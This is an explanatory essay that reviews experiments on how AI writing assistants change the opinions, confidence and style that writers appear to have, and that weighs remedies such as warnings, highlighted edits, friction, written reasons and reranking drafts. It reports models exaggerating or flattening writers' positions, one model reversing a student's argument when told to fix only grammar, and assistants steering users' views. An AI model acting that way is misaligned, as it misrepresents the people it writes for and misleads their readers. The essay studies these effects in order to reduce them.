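Readers also thought the writers were better educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers. The size of these effects varied somewhat across the three models, but their direction was almost always the same.

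An average shift of 4.5 points is small, and a writer comparing two paragraphs might well not notice it. But the shift varied widely between writers. Those whose own paragraphs seemed unconfident (at the 10th percentile) gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence from AI, while those who already seemed confident (at the 90th) gained 2.6. Some of that gap is probably chance, because a paragraph that happened to get harsh readers would tend to score better in any second version. But if the effect is mostly real, readers lose a way of telling hesitant writers from confident ones.

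The model distorted less when it had more of the writer's own text, and having a finished paragraph removed about half of the distortion. Across the 20 attributes that readers scored out of 100, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's rating and 10.2 when it had the list of reasons. When it had the full paragraph, the average change was 6.0 points if it was told to improve the text and 4.8 if it was told to rewrite it.

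### Endorsement or oversight

The writers preferred the AI version in 63.0% of cases, and in 52.1% of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Convenience alone can't explain this, because they had already written their own paragraphs. Someone who struggles to put a view into words may recognise it when a model states it well, and a clumsy paragraph can also misrepresent its author. On this reading, the writers left the drafts alone because the drafts expressed their views accurately, and it is unfair to call this help with expression "distortion".

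Röttger and colleagues also asked the same writers which effects of AI assistance they would accept. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, their average acceptance was 80.8 for seeming clearer and 72.5 for seeming more informative, but only 35.0 for seeming more politically extreme. Yet the paragraphs they approved did, on average, make them seem more politically extreme.

That isn't necessarily a contradiction. The question concerned AI assistance in general, and a writer who dislikes seeming more extreme might still accept 4.5 points of it in return for 23 points of informativeness. A choice between two whole paragraphs doesn't show which quality decided it. The 52.1% doesn't settle the matter either, because it amounts to about a third of all cases, and a writer can sincerely believe that a paragraph reflects their opinion without knowing how strangers will read it. Writers who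 know how unsure they are may read that doubt into a sentence that doesn't express it.

The most direct evidence is a supplementary comparison in which Röttger and colleagues had writers answer some of the same questions about themselves that readers answered about them, such as how confident the writer was. Readers' impressions were less accurate when AI had helped with the writing. If AI had only helped writers express their views more clearly, those impressions should have become more accurate. This is an average result, though, and readers may well have understood some writers better with AI's help.

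A writer's sense of ownership doesn't settle whether an edited draft says what they think, either. In an exploratory survey, *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) found that people disown work when they merely approve a model's suggestions and keep a sense of ownership when they lead, iterate or rewrite. Yet *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes people who relied heavily on AI drafts, often made only incremental edits, and still felt ownership and satisfaction.

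Some people also seem to give up part of their voice knowingly. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a model however they liked. About half of those 55 used it heavily. These heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without a model rated theirs, but were just as satisfied with them.

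Writers in Röttger's study probably endorsed the better prose and mostly missed the stronger opinion that came with it. Not knowing that such shifts happen can't fully explain this, because warning writers about them didn't reliably change how often they edited. A better test would be to ask writers to predict how readers will rate them, then compare the predictions with the ratings. Writers who predicted that they would come across as more extreme and sent the text anyway would be endorsing the stronger opinion.

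### A style that survives editing

Perhaps people edit little because a political question from a researcher doesn't matter much to them. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, chose writing tasks that should matter to people, such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. The 81 participants each picked six tasks from a list of eight. They wrote two of the six alone. For the other four, they listed some details, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and had at least two minutes to make it sound like themselves.

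Participants made real changes to the drafts. One changed "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Others replaced "cozy" with "comfortable", added religious language to a eulogy or changed a Zoom call to a WhatsApp call. Participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of the documents.

Baumler and colleagues measured style with a model that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts by the same author tend to be close together. Editing moved the drafts towards the participant's unassisted writing, by a little over half a standard deviation, and away from the drafting model's. The texts also moved closer to the participant's own style than to other people's. But the edited texts were still much closer to the drafting model's writing than to the participant's (a gap of 1.43 standard deviations), and closer to other participants' edited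 drafts than to anything the participant had written alone.

The participants didn't notice this. They rated their edited drafts and the texts they had written themselves as equally representative of their style. Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations. People may overlook the model's habits, perhaps because they look for well-known signs such as "delve" and the em dash. Or the measurement may pick up features that people don't consider part of their style and so have no reason to fix.

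The experiment doesn't show which of these is right, and it may exaggerate the gap. Each person's unassisted texts came from different tasks than the edited ones, so someone's vows might be compared with their apology. The details were also fictional, and nobody was going to receive the letters. No friends of the writers read the texts, though a friend might be the best judge of whether an edited eulogy sounds like its writer.

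### How a suggestion becomes the default

The interviews in *Reactive Writers* help explain why a person with strong views and full editing rights may leave a model's text in place. Bhat and colleagues studied 19 people who wrote about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that secretly favoured one side. Immediately after each session, the researchers replayed it to the writer and asked what they had been thinking when each suggestion appeared.

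Suggestions typically appeared while writers were pausing to think. The writers then stopped working out what to say and started reading, because judging a finished sentence takes less effort than composing one. They began asking themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion rather than what they thought about the topic. One said, "For me, suggestions are more like a default." Another left suggested text in if they agreed with it.

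Most people agree with many more statements than they would choose to make, and which ones they choose is part of their opinion. A writer's agreement with a draft is therefore weak evidence that it says what they think. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". The participant found each sentence acceptable, but together they made a different argument from the one intended. Trust also grew with use. After about four sentences, another participant began pressing Tab without reading to the end.

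Writers then adapted what they had accepted, adding examples from their own lives or swapping "however" for "but". This made the text feel like theirs, but the model's framing stayed. The framing sometimes stayed even when writers resisted it. One participant, who noticed and disliked the assistant's positive slant, wrote rebuttals and so devoted the essay to points the model had raised.

People may stay closer to a complete answer than to a partial one. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which 47 people's wording, structure and sentiment moved towards a suggestion they had seen, mainly in a task where the model supplied a fully formed answer. A looser, scaffolded suggestion had less effect. One task was analytical and the other creative, so the task itself may explain some of the difference. If complete answers do have more influence, Röttger's writers would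 be more strongly affected, because they received whole paragraphs.

### From what people write to what they believe

A writing assistant could change its user's mind. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a post about social media, either alone or with a version of GPT-3 instructed to argue one side. People with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those whose own view the model opposed, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced.

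Jakesch and colleagues made the model as one-sided as they could to find out whether such influence was possible. Bhat and colleagues later reanalysed 1,291 of the same sessions to study how it happens. They found that people who saw a suggestion on a topic, such as addiction, had about four times the odds of writing about it. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when counting only the words people typed themselves. Because the model was continuing the writer's own text, some of its suggestions will have followed the writer's topic instead of setting it. But the assistants were assigned at random, and people given the critical one wrote much more about addiction and bullying than people without AI did.

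A follow-up led by researchers at Cornell University extended the finding to questions such as the death penalty. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, people's attitudes moved towards the AI's position even when they used none of its text. A decision log would show only that these people rejected every suggestion.

### More extreme or more neutral

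Models don't always make opinions stronger. In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, the share of essays that took no side on money and happiness was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the model than among people without one. The heavy users chose to rely on it, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with. The instructions probably matter too. Röttger's writers gave the model a position to argue, if only as a number, while someone who asks for an essay on an open question leaves the position to the model, which tends to weigh both sides. A person with a firm view could therefore get a draft that overstates or understates it, depending on how they ask.

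Asking a model for smaller edits doesn't reliably stop it from changing the author's meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues also gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. One student had argued that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, instructed to correct only the grammar, reversed the student's reason by writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, but dropped the "perhaps" and added a condition. The models had also seen an expert's comments on each essay, which may have prompted some changes of substance. But a student who expected only grammar corrections would have had little reason to reread the argument.

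The direction in which a model shifts a draft's opinion can depend on the topic. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested subjects while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Software scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The models tended to push posts towards gun control and against atheism, even among rewrites that stayed on the writer's side. When asked directly, the models gave answers favourable to atheism, so those answers would not have predicted the shift against it. The experiment shows the kinds of shift a reviewer would have to catch, but because no person reviewed the rewrites, it doesn't show how much a reviewer would miss.

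### What the shift does to readers

In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues tested whether the changed impressions affect what readers do. They took 200 pairs of paragraphs in which the AI version had changed readers' impressions most and 200 in which it had changed them least. In one test, 802 new readers received 20 pence for each paragraph they read and could send any part of it to the author. They knew that the sum would triple and that the author could return some of it, so sending more was a sign of trust. Readers sent the author 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The difference was 0.58 pence for the least distorted pairs and 2.49 pence for the most distorted.

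In the other test, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved their ratings 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than human-written ones. This advantage was 2.87 points for the most distorted paragraphs and undetectable for the least distorted.

These results don't show that exaggerated opinions persuade people, because the measure of distortion averaged all 20 scored attributes, including clarity and informativeness. AI changed impressions most where the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the most distorted pairs may simply be those with one poor paragraph and one good one. Still, readers gave money to an author partly because of qualities a model had supplied.

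Small shifts could also add up when many people use the same model. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe this with a standard model of how opinions spread, in which people repeatedly average their original view with the views they read. Suppose everyone starts at 0.50 on a scale from against to in favour, and an AI tool moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.70. A single edit then turns 0.50 into 0.52. If people give their original view a weight of 20% and the posts they read 80%, opinion settles where

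x = 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1 × 0.70),

which gives x ≈ 0.56. The final shift is almost three times the size of the first one, because people respond to posts that the tool has already moved and the tool then moves their replies. Real users don't all run their posts through one tool, so the example shows a mechanism and is no forecast.

### What softening can repair

Softening helps when a draft's claim is stronger than its author's view, the problem that Röttger's readers noticed. Suppose a writer puts their support for compulsory vaccination at 65 out of 100, mainly because they worry about an elderly parent. The draft reads, "Compulsory vaccination is essential to protect the NHS, and the benefits clearly outweigh any objections." They could change this to "On balance I support compulsory vaccination, though I'm uneasy about forcing people." The edit takes a few seconds and brings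 the claim's strength close to 65. One of Bhat's participants made a similar but smaller edit, deleting "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because they weren't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms.

That edit kept the model's sentence and its choice of subject. In the vaccination example, the writer would have to remove the protection of the NHS, which was never their reason, and add the parent, who is missing. They may not think to do this, because they probably agree that the NHS needs protecting and would mark the claim as kept. Labelling claims one at a time can't show that a text made up of acceptable claims has the wrong emphasis.

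Softening would also do little to change the impression that the writer is richer, calmer or better educated than they are, because that impression comes from the prose as a whole. If the writer holds a firm view, softening a neutral draft would take it further from what they think. Someone who firmly believes that money doesn't bring happiness has to remove hedges from an essay that weighs both sides, or start again.

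Softening a paragraph may also remove some of what its writer liked about it. Readers who found a writer more extreme also tended to find them more confident and clearer (correlations of 0.60 and 0.52). When Röttger and colleagues got the models to produce less extreme drafts, fewer writers preferred those drafts to their own.

The hardest case is a writer whose opinion changed as they read the draft. When they check the text, it matches what they now think, so they rightly see nothing to soften. If they had written down a rating of their opinion before seeing the draft, they could at least tell that it had changed, and then ask whether the model had given them a good reason to change it.

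## Do warnings, forced choices and written reasons help?

Asking writers to record their opinion before they see a draft would add one small step to their work. Researchers have tested other additions, including a pop-up warning and a change in the model's output. A useful addition should lead people to reject more bad text without rejecting more good text.

### Warnings about what AI tends to do

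A warning is the easiest addition, and major chat programs already warn users about mistakes. In late 2025, Röttger and colleagues used warnings to find out why writers in their first experiment had approved paragraphs that made them seem more extreme than they wanted. If the writers didn't know about the effect, a warning about it should change what they do.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 669 new writers in four groups. Three groups had to acknowledge a pop-up warning before they edited the model's paragraph, and again before they chose between it and their own. The fourth group saw no warning. One group read that AI tends to make their writing seem clearer and more relevant, another read that it tends to make them seem more extreme and less open to changing their views, and a third read both messages.

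Writers who saw no warning edited 23.1% of the paragraphs and preferred the model's version to their own 57.8% of the time. None of the warnings reliably changed either figure. With 154 to 185 writers per group, the experiment could have missed a change of about five percentage points in the edit rate, but a warning with so small an effect would be a weak safeguard.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers prefer the model's text, which may go slightly too far. A writer who believes that AI tends to exaggerate can still miss that "essential" is too strong in the second sentence, because the warning doesn't point to it. The study found that warned writers didn't make noticeably more edits, but it can't show whether they made better ones, because no readers rated these paragraphs.

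A general note about accuracy doesn't seem to be enough either. All the students in the experiment by Tao and colleagues saw a line saying that AI content can include mistakes, but nearly a third of those who didn't have to give reasons still accepted all eight suggestions, half of which were flawed. Every group saw the note, so the experiment can't rule out that it helped a little.

### Confirming each change

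A confirmation step asks the user to approve a particular change. *TreeWriter* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor for long documents with such a step. When its AI assistant proposes new wording, a dialogue box shows the original beside the highlighted changes. The user can accept the proposal or rewrite it first, and the editor saves earlier versions in case they change their mind.

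Twelve students at one university tried TreeWriter in sessions of about two and a half hours. Each revised a 4,000-word article and wrote an 800-word essay, once with TreeWriter and once with Google Docs and its Gemini assistant. They rated their control over edits at 5.0 out of 7 with TreeWriter and 3.75 with Google Docs. One student said the highlighted changes made it quicker to compare versions. Another noticed that the assistant had turned a point about plagiarism into one about cheating.

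Yet many of the students said they often accepted suggestions without inspecting them closely. The study included no planted errors and doesn't report how often this happened, so it can't show how many bad changes they accepted. With only 12 students, the difference in the control ratings is also uncertain. Still, the two findings are plausible together, because the dialogue makes checking easier for people who want to check but still lets others approve everything with a click.

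Eight researchers also used TreeWriter for two months to write a long review article and two grant applications together. One of them said that when a colleague had written a section, it was hard to tell which parts came from the model.

### Marking the model's text

The editor in *Who Owns the Text?* shows suggestions in grey until the writer accepts them. When Zhang and colleagues tested it, accepted suggestions supplied about 31% of the words in the proposals and 28% in the cover letters. People also edited these texts less than the emails they wrote without AI. In several drafts, the suggestions sounded more confident than the writer's surrounding text justified.

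The grey text may have made people choose more carefully, but the experiment can't show this because every version with AI used the same marking. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also propose, but did not build, permanent marks on the model's text and a running figure for its share of the draft.

Even permanent marks would give a writer little help in deciding what to check. If a third of a page is grey, a harmless linking phrase looks the same as an invented statistic. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) describes InkSync, an editor that instead marks suggestions that add new information. A model can usually detect that a fact wasn't in the author's draft, even when it can't detect that the fact is false. When the researchers labelled 200 suggestions by hand without seeing the model's labels, they agreed with it on 97.5%.

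If a suggestion adds new information, InkSync shows a warning and a "Verify" button next to the "accept" and "dismiss" options. The button produces a few search queries, and clicking one opens its results in a new browser tab. The writer then decides whether the claim is right. InkSync's separate audit view highlights all the model's text still in the document, so a second person can check it later.

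The researchers added these features because of an earlier test, without planted errors, in which 52 people customised sales emails for a fictional travel agency. At least 14.8% of the emails written with a conversational assistant contained a major factual error, compared with 6% of those written without one. One such error was recommending a zoo that had closed years before.

For the main test, 35 people wrote similar emails about trips to Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia. The researchers told the model to put subtle errors in about half of its replies. People kept 23.4% of the wrong suggestions out of their emails without the warnings, and 43.5% with the warnings and the search queries.

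That is a large improvement, but people still accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions. They checked about two of the six suggestions they received in a session. A check took 44 seconds on average, so checking all six would have taken most of the five-minute task. The study also lists the email without warnings as everyone's first task. If people did the tasks in that order, some of the gain may have come from practice or from having already noticed errors.

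The result compares well with the disclaimers, perhaps because the InkSync warning concerns one specific suggestion and comes with a way to check it. Among other differences between the two experiments, a travel fact has a right answer that anyone can look up. The approach is suited to catching invented references and wrong numbers. It might miss an overstatement such as "prevents relapse", because that adds no new name, date or figure.

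### Slowing people down

People can ignore marks and warnings, but friction makes them stop first. Much of the interest in friction as a remedy for overreliance on AI goes back to an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The experiment was about food because doctors and judges are hard to recruit, while anyone can make choices about a meal.

The analysis covers 199 people recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained less. A simulated AI gave advice, which was wrong a quarter of the time because the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others, depending on their group, first had to click to request the advice, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds.

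The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace when the advice was wrong.

| How people received the advice | Followed the wrong advice | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 64% | 8% |
| With friction | 48% | 27% |
| No advice | (none to follow) | 49% |

Friction helped on questions where the advice was wrong, but people did much better on those questions with no advice at all. Across all the questions, friction made no reliable difference to accuracy. The averages suggest that this was because people rejected some good advice along with the bad. The three kinds of friction worked about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over waiting.

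The benefit was clearest among people who enjoy demanding mental work, and they also liked and trusted the versions with friction less than the ordinary ones. A company that asked its users which version they preferred might therefore remove the one that helped them most. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and choosing an ingredient from a list of ten is much simpler than judging a paragraph.

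### Making students give reasons

Tao and colleagues adapted the idea to writing. They randomly divided a data science class into three groups. Students in the "selection-only" group accepted or rejected each of the eight suggestions separately. Those in the "justification" group did the same but also had to write a brief reason for each decision. The main comparison is between these two groups, which had 129 students in total. Of these, 59 said they had already used AI on their proposals, mostly to improve the writing.

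Two of the four flawed suggestions were the invented theory and the unrelated data source described earlier. A third gave a logically wrong interpretation of what the results might show, and the fourth advised putting the main hypothesis after a long background section, which is the wrong structure for a short proposal. One researcher checked 152 of the model's suggestions and found that 147 were sound or flawed as intended.

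| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Average number accepted out of four flawed | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Average number accepted out of four sound | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median time, other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

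Having to give reasons reduced students' acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%, or from an average of 2.6 to 1.6 of the four flawed suggestions per student. Acceptance fell for all four kinds of flaw. Students accepted sound suggestions at least as often as before, so they did not become more suspicious of everything. This result is better than that of the experiment with meals. Even so, about a third of the suggestions that students accepted with reasons were flawed (1.6 of 5.1), and the revised drafts would have contained those flaws.

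A third group was meant to test whether separate decisions help on their own. These students first chose whether to accept all the suggestions, reject all of them or accept some, as in many commercial tools. Those who chose "some" should then have been able to pick several, but a configuration error let them pick only one. The error made their individual picks unusable but did not affect the first choice, in which 20 of the 62 students (32%) accepted all the suggestions.

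That is almost the same as the 31% in the group that decided on each suggestion separately without giving reasons. Tao and colleagues infer that extra clicks don't make people think. The evidence fits the objection that people without an "accept all" button would just click through the list. But with groups of this size, the true difference could be 15 points in either direction, and the error makes it impossible to compare how many flawed suggestions the two groups accepted.

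### What the reasons said

Many students met the requirement with very little thought. The most common reason for accepting a flawed suggestion was vague approval, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Some relied on a rule of thumb, such as "extra evidence always nice" in response to the invented theory. Others repeated the suggestion's stated benefit, that the change would improve the flow. Some students wrote "Not really necessary" beside every flawed suggestion. This led to the right decision each time but doesn't show that they had found anything wrong.

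The reasons also show which flaws students could detect. Of the 64 students who gave reasons, 22 pointed out faulty logic in the interpretation of results, which they could find by reading the suggestion carefully. Only 14 questioned whether the invented theory or its references were accurate. One of them looked for the theory and concluded that the journal's name sounded made up. Another 18 rejected the suggestion only because it contradicted their argument or seemed irrelevant to it. These students might have rejected a real theory for the same reason, and Tao and colleagues worry that some of them believe academic writing should avoid counterarguments.

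All these rejections count as successes in the 41% figure, so it is a fair measure of what got into the drafts but overstates how many students had learned to recognise a fabrication. Those who did recognise one often knew the subject already. Written reasons may therefore help well-prepared students most, much as friction most clearly benefited people who enjoy hard thinking. The researchers could not test this against students' earlier knowledge because the class responded anonymously.

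It is also unclear why the requirement worked. Writing a reason may make people examine a suggestion, but it also keeps them on the page longer and may make them suspect that something is wrong. Suspicion alone probably doesn't explain the result, because it should also have made students reject sound suggestions more often. To separate the effect of reasoning from that of extra time, another group could write something unrelated for just as long before each decision.

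### The price of a reason

Among students who did not accept everything, those who gave reasons took about three minutes longer over the eight suggestions, or 22 seconds per suggestion. In this class, the extra time was worth it because it kept out one flawed suggestion. But half of the suggestions were flawed by design, far more than a current model would normally produce.

Suppose instead that one suggestion in 50 is flawed, and that requiring written reasons still makes reviewers less likely to accept a flawed suggestion, by 24 percentage points. A reviewer would have to write reasons for about 208 suggestions to keep out one more flawed one (1 / (0.02 × 0.24)). At 22 seconds each, that takes about 76 minutes. This might be worthwhile for a drug dose or a criminal charge, but probably not for punctuation. The effect might also shrink when errors are rare, because reviewers would get used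 to writing "fine" as their reason.

The experiment took place once, in one ungraded class at an American university. Students might give better reasons if the work were graded, or only more polished ones. Nobody assessed the revised proposals, so the experiment doesn't show whether the students' writing improved. It also doesn't show whether a doctor who wrote reasons every day would still think about them after a month.

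Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who already require 50 to 75 words of justification for each use of a model's output, but they found only one earlier study of such a requirement. In that study, Saudi students kept logs of their prompts, decisions and reasons. The students' writing became more fluent, and they reported thinking more critically. But the logs were part of a broader course on working with AI, so the improvement may have come from the teaching.

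### Changing what the model offers

All these methods rely on a person to catch the problem. The alternative is to give the person a better draft, which Röttger and colleagues tried in a third study with 769 writers and 2,543 readers from December 2025 to January 2026. They wanted to stop the model from making writers seem more politically extreme. The model wrote from each writer's list of reasons, the kind of input that had produced the strongest effect in the first study.

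The simplest fix the researchers tried was adding 113 words to the model's instructions. These explained that AI makes opinions seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and told the model not to distort the writer's position. The model's paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale without the extra instructions and 6.2 points more extreme with them, a difference that could have been due to chance.

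Reranking worked better. It means having a model write several versions and using a separate scoring program to choose one. In this study, it had four steps:

1. The researchers used readers' ratings from the first study to train a model that predicts where readers will place a paragraph on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour).
2. They trained a second model to predict, from a writer's list of reasons, where readers would have placed the paragraph that the writer would have written alone.
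3. The writing assistant produced ten versions of the paragraph.
4. The program chose the version whose predicted strength was closest to the writer's, with a larger penalty for being too extreme than for being too moderate.

For example, suppose a writer's own paragraph would probably score 70, which is 20 points above the middle of the scale. A version that scores 78 is 8 points too extreme, and the program multiplies this by 0.688 for a penalty of 5.5. A version that scores 60 is 10 points too moderate, which is multiplied by 0.448 for a penalty of 4.5. The program would therefore choose the version that scores 60, even though 78 is closer to 70. The researchers based the two multipliers on how many writers in the first study objected to each kind of distortion.

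Reranking cut the average effect from 7.4 points to 3.4, but individual writers could still get a paragraph that was too strong or too weak. In tests, the second model's prediction of where the writer's own paragraph would score was off by about nine points on average. The formula also compares only distances from the middle of the scale, so a version that scored 30 and argued the opposite side would count as a perfect match for a target of 70. An assistant working from the writer's own reasons should rarely produce such a version.

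Reranking made writers less likely to prefer the model's paragraph to their own: they did so in 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% without it. Readers tend to see forceful writers as confident and clear, so choosing less extreme versions also removed some of what the writers wanted. Reranking reduced AI's boost to writers' apparent confidence and clarity by about 27%, and its boost to their apparent knowledge by 17%.

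Röttger and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that gives AI companies little incentive to make the change. That seems right for the companies, since they compete for users. The fall in preference matters less if the goal is writers' control over the text, because a writer who turns down the model's paragraph can send their own, which expresses their view in words they chose.

Reranking works even if the writer reads nothing. But this was one study of one kind of distortion, and it relied on thousands of paragraphs that readers had already rated. A company would need new ratings to correct another distortion, such as a doctor's reply that sounds too reassuring. Reranking by strength would also leave a wrong reason in place, such as protecting the NHS in the earlier vaccination example.
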